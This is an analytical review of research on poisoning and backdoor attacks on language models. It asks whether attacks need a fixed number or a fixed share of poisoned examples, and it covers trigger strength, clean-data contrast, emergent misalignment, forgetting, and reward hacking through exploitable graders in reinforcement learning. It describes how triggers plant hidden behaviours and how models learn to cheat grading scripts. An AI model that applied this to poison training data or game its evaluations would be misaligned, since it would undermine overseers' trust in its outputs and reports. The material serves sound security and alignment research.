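Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied a learner that estimates the probability of each of two labels. Each training example has a fixed probability ρ of being poisoned. For a poisoned example, the attacker shifts the input by a constant amount in some direction and changes the label to the target. The researchers assume that clean inputs become less common with distance from the centre of their class. If the trigger is long enough, their main upper bound is

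error on triggered inputs ≤ R/ρ + C × (T/ρ)^u

R is the model's average error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and C and u are constants, with u between 0 and 1. T measures how far clean data extend in the trigger's direction. It is the probability that, along that direction, a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class.

The first term covers the case where all the error falls on the triggered inputs. If they make up 1% of the mixture, the error on them could be 100 times the average. The second term accounts for confusion between clean and triggered inputs, and it shrinks as the trigger moves inputs further from the clean data.

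When clean inputs do not vary in the trigger's direction, T is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that any shift in that direction, however small, then succeeds. They count a shift as successful if, as the dataset grows, the errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs. They prove the same for generative models. To test this, they gave an image generator an eleventh class label that its clean data never used and paired that label with altered pictures of the digit 7. The generator learned to produce the altered pictures for the new label and still generated ordinary digits accurately.

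The result is different if clean inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) that extends in every direction. The square of the trigger's length must then grow roughly as ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger would have to be about 40% longer. More data makes the attack harder even at the same poison fraction, because the learner becomes more precise and any remaining overlap between triggered and clean inputs matters more.

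All these results hold ρ fixed, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as ρ approaches zero, as it does when a fixed number of poisoned examples sits in a growing dataset. Their bound gives a partial answer. If b of n examples are poisoned, ρ is b/n, and with T at zero the bound becomes R × n/b. If the average error R falls in proportion to 1/n, n cancels and the bound depends only on b. If R falls more slowly, the bound rises with n and eventually becomes too large to be informative. Slower rates are common for flexible learning methods, and Wang and colleagues give n^(−2/(p+2)) as typical when the inputs have p dimensions.

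They suspect that the answer depends on the learning method, and give the example of nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples. As an invented illustration, suppose 250 poisoned examples lie far from all the clean ones. If k is 100, the 100 nearest neighbours of a triggered input are all poisoned, and the backdoor works however much clean data there is. If k is instead 0.1% of a dataset of a million examples, it is 1,000, so at least 750 of the neighbours are clean and the backdoor fails. The attack may therefore need a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed percentage of the dataset, depending on how the method adjusts to larger datasets.

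### How trigger strength and regularization decide the matter

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed a simpler learner in more detail. Their classifier is linear, and each of the two clean classes follows a Gaussian distribution. A fixed fraction φ of the training examples carries the trigger and the wrong label. The trigger's direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes. The number of input dimensions, which here equals the number of parameters, grows in proportion to the number of examples, much as on the Chinchilla-optimal path. Training also penalizes large weights (regularization).

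For a squared-error loss, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger's direction is approximately

A × t / (B + C × t²)

where t is the strength of the trigger during training. A and C are roughly proportional to φ, while B does not depend on it. The weight is greatest at t = √(B/C) and declines beyond that, because the classifier can recognize a very conspicuous trigger with only a small weight. If the attacker can use only a weaker trigger later, such as a small sticker on a road sign, the classifier will barely respond to it. A stronger training trigger can thus help the defender. Flynn and colleagues also observed this peak in a small image-recognition network.

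The formula also implies that the poison fraction matters mainly when the trigger is weak. In that case, C × t² is small compared with B, the weight is about A × t / B, and a 22-fold smaller fraction produces a 22-fold weaker response. If the trigger is strong, and equally strong in training and in use, the response is the weight multiplied by t, which approaches A/C. Both A and C are roughly proportional to φ, so the fraction almost cancels out. The transition between the two cases occurs around t = √(B/C), which grows as 1/√φ, so an attacker with a 22-fold smaller fraction would need a trigger about 4.7 times as strong to reach it.

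Clean data and the penalty can both work against a weak trigger. When the trigger lies along one of the natural axes of the data, the square of the changeover strength is proportional to (λ + τs²)/φ. Here s² is the variance of clean data in the trigger's direction, λ is the strength of the penalty, and τ is a positive number that the rest of the problem determines. If clean data never vary in that direction, s² is zero and only the penalty works against the trigger.

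The result depends on how the penalty grows with the dataset. Flynn and colleagues add it to the average loss per example, which has the same effect as adding a penalty n times as large to the total loss. Every extra clean example therefore adds to the penalty that the poison must overcome, even if it is unrelated to the trigger. If the penalty on the total loss stayed fixed, λ would shrink as 1/n. With a fixed poison count, φ also shrinks as 1/n, so the two changes would cancel and only the count would matter. Even when clean data never contain the trigger, the required count is therefore guaranteed to stay flat only if regularization does not grow too quickly with the dataset.

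This last step extends the formula beyond what Flynn and colleagues proved, because their theorems assume that φ stays fixed as the dataset grows. Their experiments used a φ of 5%, about 30,000 times the smallest fraction in the gibberish runs. However, they and Wang and colleagues agree that a trigger is most effective in the direction in which clean data vary least. Non-competition predicts this, because clean examples provide the least information about inputs that differ in that direction.

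### Clean examples that create a backdoor

In the theories so far, clean data at best does not weaken the attack. Clarke and colleagues showed that it can help the attacker, since their model answered in German only after they mixed clean number lists with the poisoned ones. They found the same pattern in an experiment on misalignment, in which a model gives answers that are harmful or against human interests.

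The poisoned examples in this experiment showed reward hacking, in which an assistant games the stated test of success instead of doing the task properly. Each included a standing instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script, and this instruction served as the trigger. Developers use such instructions, known as inoculation prompts, in the hope that the model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. The clean examples paired an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant with the original model's own answers to similar tasks.

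After training only on poisoned examples, an 8-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 7% of general questions when the trigger was present, compared with 4% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the training examples were poisoned, it gave misaligned answers to 16%. Every training set had 970 examples, so the rate more than doubled even though the number of poisoned examples fell from 970 to 194. With the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4%. These figures are averages over three runs, taken at the point in each run where misalignment under the trigger was highest, so their exact size deserves some caution.

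Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The model can link the unwanted trait either to the task, meaning the kind of request and the form of the answer, or to the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so either link fits the data, and the penalty determines which one the model learns. The researchers assume that the task is a much larger feature than the trigger, so a small coefficient on the task is enough to fit the data and incurs a smaller penalty. The model therefore links the trait to the task. In ordinary conversation the trigger occurs without the task, so the trait does not appear.

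Matching clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so attributing the trait to the task now causes errors. The trigger becomes the better explanation, and it carries the trait into ordinary conversation. With b poisoned and M clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears there is

L = 1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + q × M))

The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The penalty acts like adding imaginary examples without the trait, a of them containing only the task and c containing only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. L is then 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and 76% when 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 are added. Both values are close to the measured rates of German answers, but this doesn't test the theory because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

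A better test is whether the kind of clean data matters as q implies. In the misalignment experiment, the rate fell from 16% to 10% when the researchers replaced the matching clean examples with general instructions. With mathematical word problems it was 6%, no higher than with poison alone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* also attributes failures of inoculation prompts to a lack of contrast. If every training example has the same prompt, nothing in the data shows that the unwanted trait should be absent under other prompts.

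Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, where the mechanism is easier to see. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network could learn either that the patch means 7 or that the digits 0 to 4 count as 7. After training on these pictures and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it classified patched pictures of those four digits as 7 only 10% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 61%. Adding 9,000 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6%.

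The model almost always classified patched pictures of the digits 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean pictures. These inputs resembled the poisoned ones, so the contrast between patched and clean pictures mainly determined how far the backdoor spread to other inputs. This explains why the effect did not appear in the GPT-3.5 experiment, where the test questions resembled the poisoned ones.

The regression uses the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, not the fraction. As the amount of matching clean data grows without limit, L approaches b/(b + c). This has the same form as 250/(250 + k), with the penalty replacing natural occurrences of the trigger. A pretraining corpus contains an enormous amount of ordinary text without the trigger. If even a little of it provides useful contrast, L will already be close to this limit, and more clean text will barely change it. The regression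 therefore gives no reason to expect the gibberish backdoor to get stronger as the corpus grows.

Two of the results do not fit the regression. Without matching clean data, L should never exceed about 3% with these constants, yet one model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding clean data also weakened the effect again once poison was so sparse that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Most batches in the gibberish runs probably contained no poison either, yet those runs showed no clear dilution. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, may be part of the reason. The regression leaves it out, but with the simplest optimizer the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues also studied only fine-tuning, mostly of two small language models.

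### What the best answer leaves out

The best probability explains why clean data need not dilute a backdoor, but not why 250 documents are enough when 100 are not. If clean text never contains the trigger, the best probability of the bad output is already 100% with one poisoned document. With a penalty, this probability would rise with the number of poisoned documents, but only gradually. If c were 150, for example, b/(b + c) would be 40% with 100 poisoned documents and 63% with 250.

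Training may stop before the model reaches the best answer. Suppose the log-odds of gibberish after the trigger, ln(p/(1 − p)), start at −10, and each poisoned document raises them by 0.06 × (1 − p). The factor 1 − p is included because the gradient shrinks as the model comes to expect gibberish. Clean documents leave the log-odds unchanged. After 100 poisoned documents p is 2%, after 250 it is 79%, and after 500 it is 94%. These figures are invented to resemble the experiments, but they show how a fairly sharp threshold can depend only on the number of poisoned documents.

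In this sketch, models of every size need the same number of poisoned documents only if they start from similar log-odds and learn about equally from each document. If the triggered behaviour does not compete with clean data, that number need not rise with the size of the corpus, but whether it falls with model size depends on sample efficiency.

The calculation also ignores any accidental effect that clean text has on the response to the trigger through shared parameters. As a rough measure, suppose each clean document counts as a small fraction w of a natural occurrence of the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents and M clean ones, the best probability is then 250/(250 + w × M). The largest corpus in the gibberish runs was equivalent to about 155 million documents, so w could be no higher than about one in 620,000 if the probability is to stay at one half or more.

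The attack's success on the 13-billion-parameter model therefore suggests that the accidental pull of each clean document was tiny, or that training ended before the pull had its full effect. w could also fall as the model grows, because a larger network has more room to keep the two behaviours apart. If w were inversely proportional to model size, w × M would stay constant along the Chinchilla-optimal path, and claim (b) would hold even though claim (a) did not.

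## Experiments in which bad and clean examples do compete

If a trigger keeps clean data from competing with poison, the two should compete when there is no trigger. Clean and bad examples then give different answers to the same questions, so the model's behavior should depend on the share of answers that are bad. Most experiments without a trigger fit this prediction. However, nearly all of them keep the dataset at one size, so the number of bad examples rises with their share and the two effects can't be separated. Better evidence comes from experiments in which clean data cover some kinds of input and only bad examples cover others.

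### Wrong labels with and without a patch

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) compares the two kinds of poison in simple image classifiers. Khan and Abusager trained the classifiers on 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the pictures. In one set of runs, they gave randomly chosen pictures a random wrong label. In the other, they created a backdoor by putting a small white square in the corner of each chosen picture and labelling the picture as class 0. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the digits.

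| Pictures poisoned | Accuracy with random wrong labels | Accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 90.1% | – |
| 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |

Wrong labels did more damage as their share rose, while the backdoor's success rate was near its maximum even at the lowest poisoning rate tested. Non-competition predicts this pattern, but the test is weak. Every run used 8,000 pictures, so raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 20% also raised their number from 400 to 1,600, and either change could explain the falling accuracy. The results also do not show how much poison the backdoor needed, because no lower rate was tested.

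Random wrong labels also compete only weakly with the right ones. When 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, each wrong class gets only about 2% of the pictures of a given digit, while the right class gets 80%. A classifier that always picks the most common label for each digit should lose no accuracy. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, came close to this, never losing more than 0.75 percentage points. A fairer comparison with the backdoor would relabel pictures as class 0 without adding the patch, so that all the wrong labels were the same.

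### Mixing correct and incorrect answers

Language models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, sometimes start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much bad data it takes to cause this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers, varying the proportion that were incorrect, and then tested it on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious behaviour.

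With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the answers were bad, or 4,500 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough, or 1,500 examples. GPT-3.5 needed only 50 to 90 triggered examples to learn to answer in German. The correct and incorrect answers in the mixtures dealt with the same kinds of request, so the non-competition explanation predicts that a model would need much more poison there.

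The numbers may also be high because emergent misalignment is a side effect that has to spread from code or health advice to other subjects, whereas the German experiment tested the same behaviour that the poison taught. That spread may take many bad examples even if clean examples do nothing to counteract them.

Measurements inside the model also suggest that the clean answers did not simply cancel the bad ones. Wang and colleagues separated the model's internal activity into patterns. One of these, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and artificially strengthening it makes GPT-4o misaligned. This pattern became substantially more active when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, well below the share needed to raise the misalignment score above zero.

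Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o on code, finance, health and law. They also used 6,000 examples in every run, so they could not separate the effect of the number of incorrect examples from the effect of their share either. In three of the four subjects, their graphs show a noticeable effect on moral alignment only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect, and mixing in incorrect code had no effect. In the results section, they call the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant, but in the discussion they report that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold over the same range. Because of this contradiction, I would not rely on the paper for a threshold.

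Some bad examples influence a model more than others, and even a careful count doesn't measure this. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced emergent misalignment to individual training examples and found that the most influential ones differ between model families and sizes. A threshold of 1,500 examples for one model and dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the threshold for another.

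A decisive version of the experiment would keep 1,500 incorrect health answers and raise the number of correct ones from 4,500 to 45,000, which would cut the incorrect share from 25% to about 3%. The misalignment should disappear if the share matters and remain if only the count does. The closest evidence comes from *SilentCall*, where more clean examples mostly confined the harmful command to requests with the trigger.

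### Bad examples that carry their own cue

In the experiments that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment*, it matters a great deal what the clean data cover. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, but their clean data were ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. They planted no trigger, but every bad example was about code, while the clean ones came from a quite different kind of conversation.

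They asked each model the same general questions in a standard test and again with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which makes the question look a little like the coding tasks. In the standard test, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. With the instruction, its rate was 22.3% when 20% of its training data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was. The rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained with the instruction when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

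Both results occurred because the clean and bad examples did not compete. A 10% share of clean conversations was enough to keep answers to the ordinary questions harmless, because only the conversations resembled those questions. The conversations did little to weaken the misalignment on questions in Python format, which resembled only the insecure code. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, the number of clean examples for each bad one fell 36-fold, from four to about a ninth, but the misalignment rate rose by only about an eighth in GPT-4o and two fifths in GPT-4.1.

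The share of bad data still had some effect, though sometimes a strange one on individual questions. On one question, GPT-4o was more often misaligned at an intermediate mixture than when almost all the data was bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models at three of the mixtures and found that this was not noise. They plotted misalignment against the percentage of insecure code, which does not show whether the number of insecure examples would have predicted it equally well.

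A cue can be an ordinary subject, such as fish. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were harmless otherwise. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned advice in 8.7% of its answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" and 4.3% of its answers to a question about making money in the maritime industry. These rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes but were much lower than with code, possibly because the clean recipes were so similar to the bad ones in everything except the fish.

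Poisoned examples can make up a smaller share of the data when a more distinctive cue marks them. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, each with the same unusual formatting instruction. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 behaves as usual by default, but when given the formatting instruction it acts like Hitler and becomes broadly misaligned. The bad examples made up 3% of the data, far below the 25% to 75% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, although the model went through the data seven times.

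These results suggest that an accidental flaw can work like a backdoor. Real training data comes in batches with their own formatting and style. If one batch contains bad answers and no other data looks like it, its style can act as an unintended trigger. Adding clean data of another kind may then make the model pass ordinary tests while leaving the bad behaviour almost intact on inputs that resemble the bad batch.

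### False claims about well-known and obscure facts

In pretraining, poison without a trigger usually takes the form of a false or one-sided claim. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For each comparison, they used 40 questions in the poison and kept 10 for testing. A model counted as preferring the planted answer if it gave that answer a higher probability than the alternative. After further training as assistants, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did.

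They ran this attack at only one poison rate, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether more clean text would have weakened it. If they divided the poison evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, more than twice what Souly and colleagues later used to plant the gibberish backdoor.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (Alber et al., 2025) reports an effect at a much lower rate. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular public dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the figures as one million tokens out of 100 billion, spread over 2,000 articles, for a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Here too, a single result at one corpus size doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of bad examples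 or on their share of the data.

Misinformation that makes up only 0.001% of the training data can still matter, because the relevant share is its share of the text on the same subject. If, to invent a figure, the training data held 10 million tokens of clean text on the affected medical subjects, a million tokens of misinformation would make up 9% of the text on those subjects. A modest rise in errors would then be unsurprising.

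By the same reasoning, obscure subjects should be an exception. Suppose someone adds 250 documents that give a false height for Mount Everest and another 250 that give a false date for a fire in a village church. Suppose also that clean text states the height once in every million tokens and the date once in every 10 billion. The table shows the share of statements on each subject that are false.

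| Clean tokens | Height of Everest | Date of the church fire |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| 260 billion | 0.1% | 91% |
| 15 trillion | 0.002% | 14% |

The claim about Everest fails even in the smallest corpus and gets weaker as the corpus grows. The claim about the fire behaves like a backdoor in the first two rows, so someone who tested it only on corpora of those sizes would conclude that a constant number of documents was enough. In a corpus as large as the one for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, the model would learn the true date instead, unless the fire was too obscure to appear in clean text. The company-preference experiment, where the effect held up as models and corpora grew about tenfold, may be a similar case.

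A false claim about an obscure fact is distinctive, and no clean examples contradict it, so memorization predicts the same exception. An experiment could tell the explanations apart by planting a false claim about a well-known fact in very unusual wording, then asking about that fact in plain language. The claim should have some effect on the answer if poison persists because it is distinctive, but almost none if the answer depends on the clean examples, unless the question repeats the unusual wording, which would then act as a trigger.

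A model's existing knowledge also competes with poisoned examples. *Layer of Truth* (2025) notes that developers increasingly update finished models by continuing their pretraining, and it studies whether repeated misinformation can overwrite facts a model has already learned. In this setting, the poison has to overcome both the earlier training on the true fact and any clean text in the new data. An obscure fact that the model never learned would not have this protection.

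### Exploitable tasks in reinforcement learning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some tasks have loopholes that let a wrong attempt earn a high score. For example, a model might stop a program before any of its tests run. Such tasks are a kind of flawed training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a check of 1,968 command-line tasks that found 323 (about 16%) exploitable.

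Competition takes a different form here, because the tasks on which cheating fails count against it. Suppose that honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, and that cheating succeeds on every exploitable task and never on a sound one. If the model cannot distinguish exploitable tasks from sound ones, cheating succeeds more often than honesty only when more than 40% of the tasks are exploitable. On hard tasks, where honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, that threshold falls to 5%. The share of exploitable tasks matters in both cases. But if those tasks have a recognizable feature, the feature works like a trigger, and the model succeeds most often by cheating on exactly those tasks, however many sound ones there are.

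Some experiments support parts of this sketch. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which compares studies of faulty grading, reports that when models can alter the program that grades them, cheating succeeds most readily where honest reward is scarce. It also reports that random errors mostly slowed learning or lowered final performance, while exploitable errors could halt progress or make performance collapse. This resembles the difference between random wrong labels and the white patch, since a model can learn to use an error only if the error follows a pattern.

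*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a cue in the task can act as a trigger. It trained two Qwen models on tasks with a loophole and added an instruction to every training prompt. The models exploited the loophole at rates near 100% during training, but almost entirely stopped when the instruction was absent. However, the instruction was about passing the test, and a less explicit cue, such as the style of one supplier's tasks, might work less well. Because every training prompt contained the instruction, the experiment also does not show how many tasks with the cue a model would need to learn the trigger.

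Several other studies compare only extremes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained some models on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and others on the same problems with every loophole closed. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers or one that rewarded correct answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a weaker grader that agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time and a stronger one that agreed 92% of the time. The stronger grader reduced cheating without ending it, but two graders differ in which errors they make as well as how many.

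*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share. Its grader accepts the correct answer to each problem and also certain wrong ones. The study keeps the overall rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varies how many problems have the same accepted wrong answer. Sharing a wrong answer across problems can either suppress or amplify cheating, so the error rate alone does not determine the outcome. Sharing might amplify cheating because a single habit earns reward on many problems, much as one rule covers all 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. No published experiment appears to have kept the number of exploitable tasks fixed while adding sound ones, which would be equivalent to adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison.

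Even that experiment would not hold the number of bad examples constant, because the model produces them itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are exploitable, and the model makes 8 attempts at each task. If it successfully cheats in 1% of its attempts at the exploitable tasks, it trains on 4 successful cheats in a full pass through all the tasks. Each one earns reward and makes cheating more likely. Once the model cheats in 90% of those attempts, a full pass contains 360 successful cheats, although the share of exploitable tasks is still 5%.

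The share of bad examples changes in the same way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks it with

q = p_H / (p_G + p_H)

where p_G is the probability that an attempt is correct and accepted, and p_H is the probability that it is wrong and accepted anyway. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time in the example above, q begins at about 0.1% and ends above 10%. In the poisoning experiments, researchers choose the poison fraction before training. Here q is partly a result of the training, so a high value may be the effect of cheating as much as its cause.

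Researchers could instead count the successful cheats up to the point where cheating rises sharply. *SimHack* (2026) collects suitable records. It samples each task up to 1,024 times before training to estimate how often the model already cheats, then labels the attempts at every training step as cheating, correct or neither. But the count would still depend on the model, because a more capable one may find a loophole sooner and so create more bad examples from the same tasks. That would look like greater sample efficiency even if the model learned no more from each example.

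Starting conditions can matter more than the number of exploitable tasks. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole. Two models, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

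## Experiments on the training schedule and forgetting

A model trains on its data in sequence, but the three explanations leave out the order of the data. The strength of a backdoor may depend on the number and size of the gradient steps the model takes on poisoned data, and on how much it forgets between them. If so, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only while forgetting is slow. This account is compatible with all three explanations, but it adds the learning rate and the batch size as factors.

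### The number and size of poisoned steps

Souly and colleagues tested whether the density of poison in a batch matters. They resumed training a half-trained copy of Pythia for 100 steps, with a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. In each poisoned batch, 10%, 25% or 50% of the 1,024 passages carried the German-switching poison. The number of clean batches in between hardly mattered. At higher densities, the model needed only slightly fewer steps to learn the switch and more poisoned passages in total, so five times as much poison in a batch had much less than five times the effect.

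This result led them to hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential steps on poisoned data. One likely reason is that training computes the gradients for a whole batch before updating the model, so similar passages in one batch mostly provide the same information. Another is that optimizers such as AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divide each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so doubling a gradient doesn't necessarily double the step.

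In the gibberish runs, nearly every poisoned document was probably the only one in its batch, so those runs cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned steps matters.

However, the number of steps cannot be all that matters. The three copies of Pythia taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training steps needed only about four fully poisoned steps to learn to switch to German, but those steps contained 4,096 passages. GPT-3.5 learned the same behaviour from 50 to 90 examples, with one example per step. The models and training methods differ, but the contrast suggests that neither steps nor examples are a reliable measure of the poison needed across all training setups.

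In the main comparison, all three Pythia copies used the low learning rate from the end of the original schedule. When Souly and colleagues gave each copy its original rate instead, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, though the results for the earliest copy were noisier. This experiment cannot show how long a model would retain a backdoor learned early.

The size of each training step also affects how many poisoned examples are needed. In GPT-3.5, raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the learning rate. If only the total length of the poisoned steps mattered, about 6 examples would have been enough at the higher setting. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates, so any figure for the number needed applies to a particular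 training setup.

### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with the poisoned examples and their matching refusals placed at the start, at the end, or throughout the data. Spreading them throughout worked best. Placing them at the end worked about as well with at least 100 poisoned examples, but failed with small numbers. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor.

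The researchers were surprised to find that 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start but not at the end, even though no later training could erase the effect of those at the end. This seems at odds with their description of poison at the start as mostly ineffective. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the behaviour harder to learn, and a comparison of dataset sizes supports this: fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end of a 1,000-example dataset than at the end of a 10,000-example one. The researchers have no good explanation for this, and earlier clean pretraining had no such effect on Pythia.

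These runs used a constant learning rate. When the rate declined to a very low value, even large amounts of poisoned data at the end of training were ineffective. The gradient-step account predicts this, since the last steps were very small.

### What further clean training erases

Clean data can also remove a backdoor after the model has learned it. Souly and colleagues gave the 142,000-step copy of Pythia five poisoned batches and then trained it on clean text for the rest of its original schedule, about 1,000 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. The learning rate was at its lowest in this stretch, which probably slowed the forgetting.

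In a second test, the researchers poisoned the half-trained copy with three mixtures until the attack almost always worked, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All three backdoors weakened, but at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's initial success rate therefore does not determine how long it will last.

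Forgetting was clearest in Llama. When the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, 100,000 examples take about 3,100 steps, but the figure's caption gives 32,000.

These results qualify the non-competition explanation, because clean text weakened the response to a trigger that it did not contain. The cause may be accidental changes to shared parameters. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, also tends to weaken the backdoor. Clean text reinforces the associations that it uses, but it neither contradicts nor reinforces the response to a trigger that never appears in it.

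Under weight decay, an update from k steps ago keeps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^k of its original size, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. For example, if η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the fraction falls to 37% after about 33,000 steps, or 70 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found, in experiments with planted benchmark questions, that stronger weight decay made models forget faster. Models always forgot faster than weight decay alone would imply, and they forgot even without it, so other changes to the parameters must also contribute.

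Clean examples that oppose the planted behaviour weaken it much faster than unrelated ones. Souly and colleagues further trained two poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they trained the models against answering in German.

### An illustration of spacing and forgetting

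If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, they are 48 million tokens apart in a corpus of 12 billion tokens and 1.04 billion apart in one of 260 billion. Suppose that each document adds an amount g to the strength of the backdoor, and that strength decays exponentially with a forgetting time of τ tokens. If Δ is the gap between documents, the strength just after the nth document is

g × (1 − e^(−nΔ/τ)) / (1 − e^(−Δ/τ))

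The product nΔ is the length of the run. If the whole run is short compared with τ, the model forgets almost nothing and the strength is about n × g, so only the count matters. If the run is much longer than τ, the strength levels off at

g / (1 − e^(−Δ/τ))

Then only the gap matters, and the poison's share of the data determines the gap. As long as the gap stays much shorter than τ, halving the share roughly halves the strength. If the gap is longer than τ, the model forgets most of what it learned from each document before it sees the next, and the strength stays close to g however many documents there are.

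| Forgetting time τ (tokens) | Strength after 250 documents in 12 billion tokens | Strength after 250 documents in 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 249 g | 220 g |
| 100 billion | 236 g | 89 g |
| 10 billion | 146 g | 10 g |
| 1 billion | 21 g | 1.5 g |

In the gibberish runs, 100 documents failed in 12 billion tokens of training and 250 worked in 260 billion. If g, τ and the strength needed were the same in every model, τ would have to be at least about 110 billion tokens. Within the 600-million-parameter runs, 100 documents failed in 6 billion tokens and 250 worked in 24 billion, which is possible with any τ above about 6 billion. The stricter requirement comes only from comparing models of different sizes, and it would disappear if larger models forgot more slowly.

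Forgetting could follow a power law instead of an exponential. Suppose what remains of an exposure after t tokens is proportional to t^(−k), with k between 0 and 1. The total strength from n evenly spaced documents in D tokens is then proportional to n × D^(−k), so the number of documents needed grows as D^k. This matches the illustrative rule for dilution, with k in place of p, so a small k means only mild dilution. Logarithmic forgetting also makes the gap less important, provided the gain from each exposure does not run out before training ends.

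### How fast models forget facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting directly. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models, and inserted passages about invented people and events. One set of passages appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. After each exposure, the model gave a higher probability to the right completion of a sentence from the passage, then lost part of the gain. The gains accumulated over repeated exposures because the model still retained some of the earlier gain when the next exposure came.

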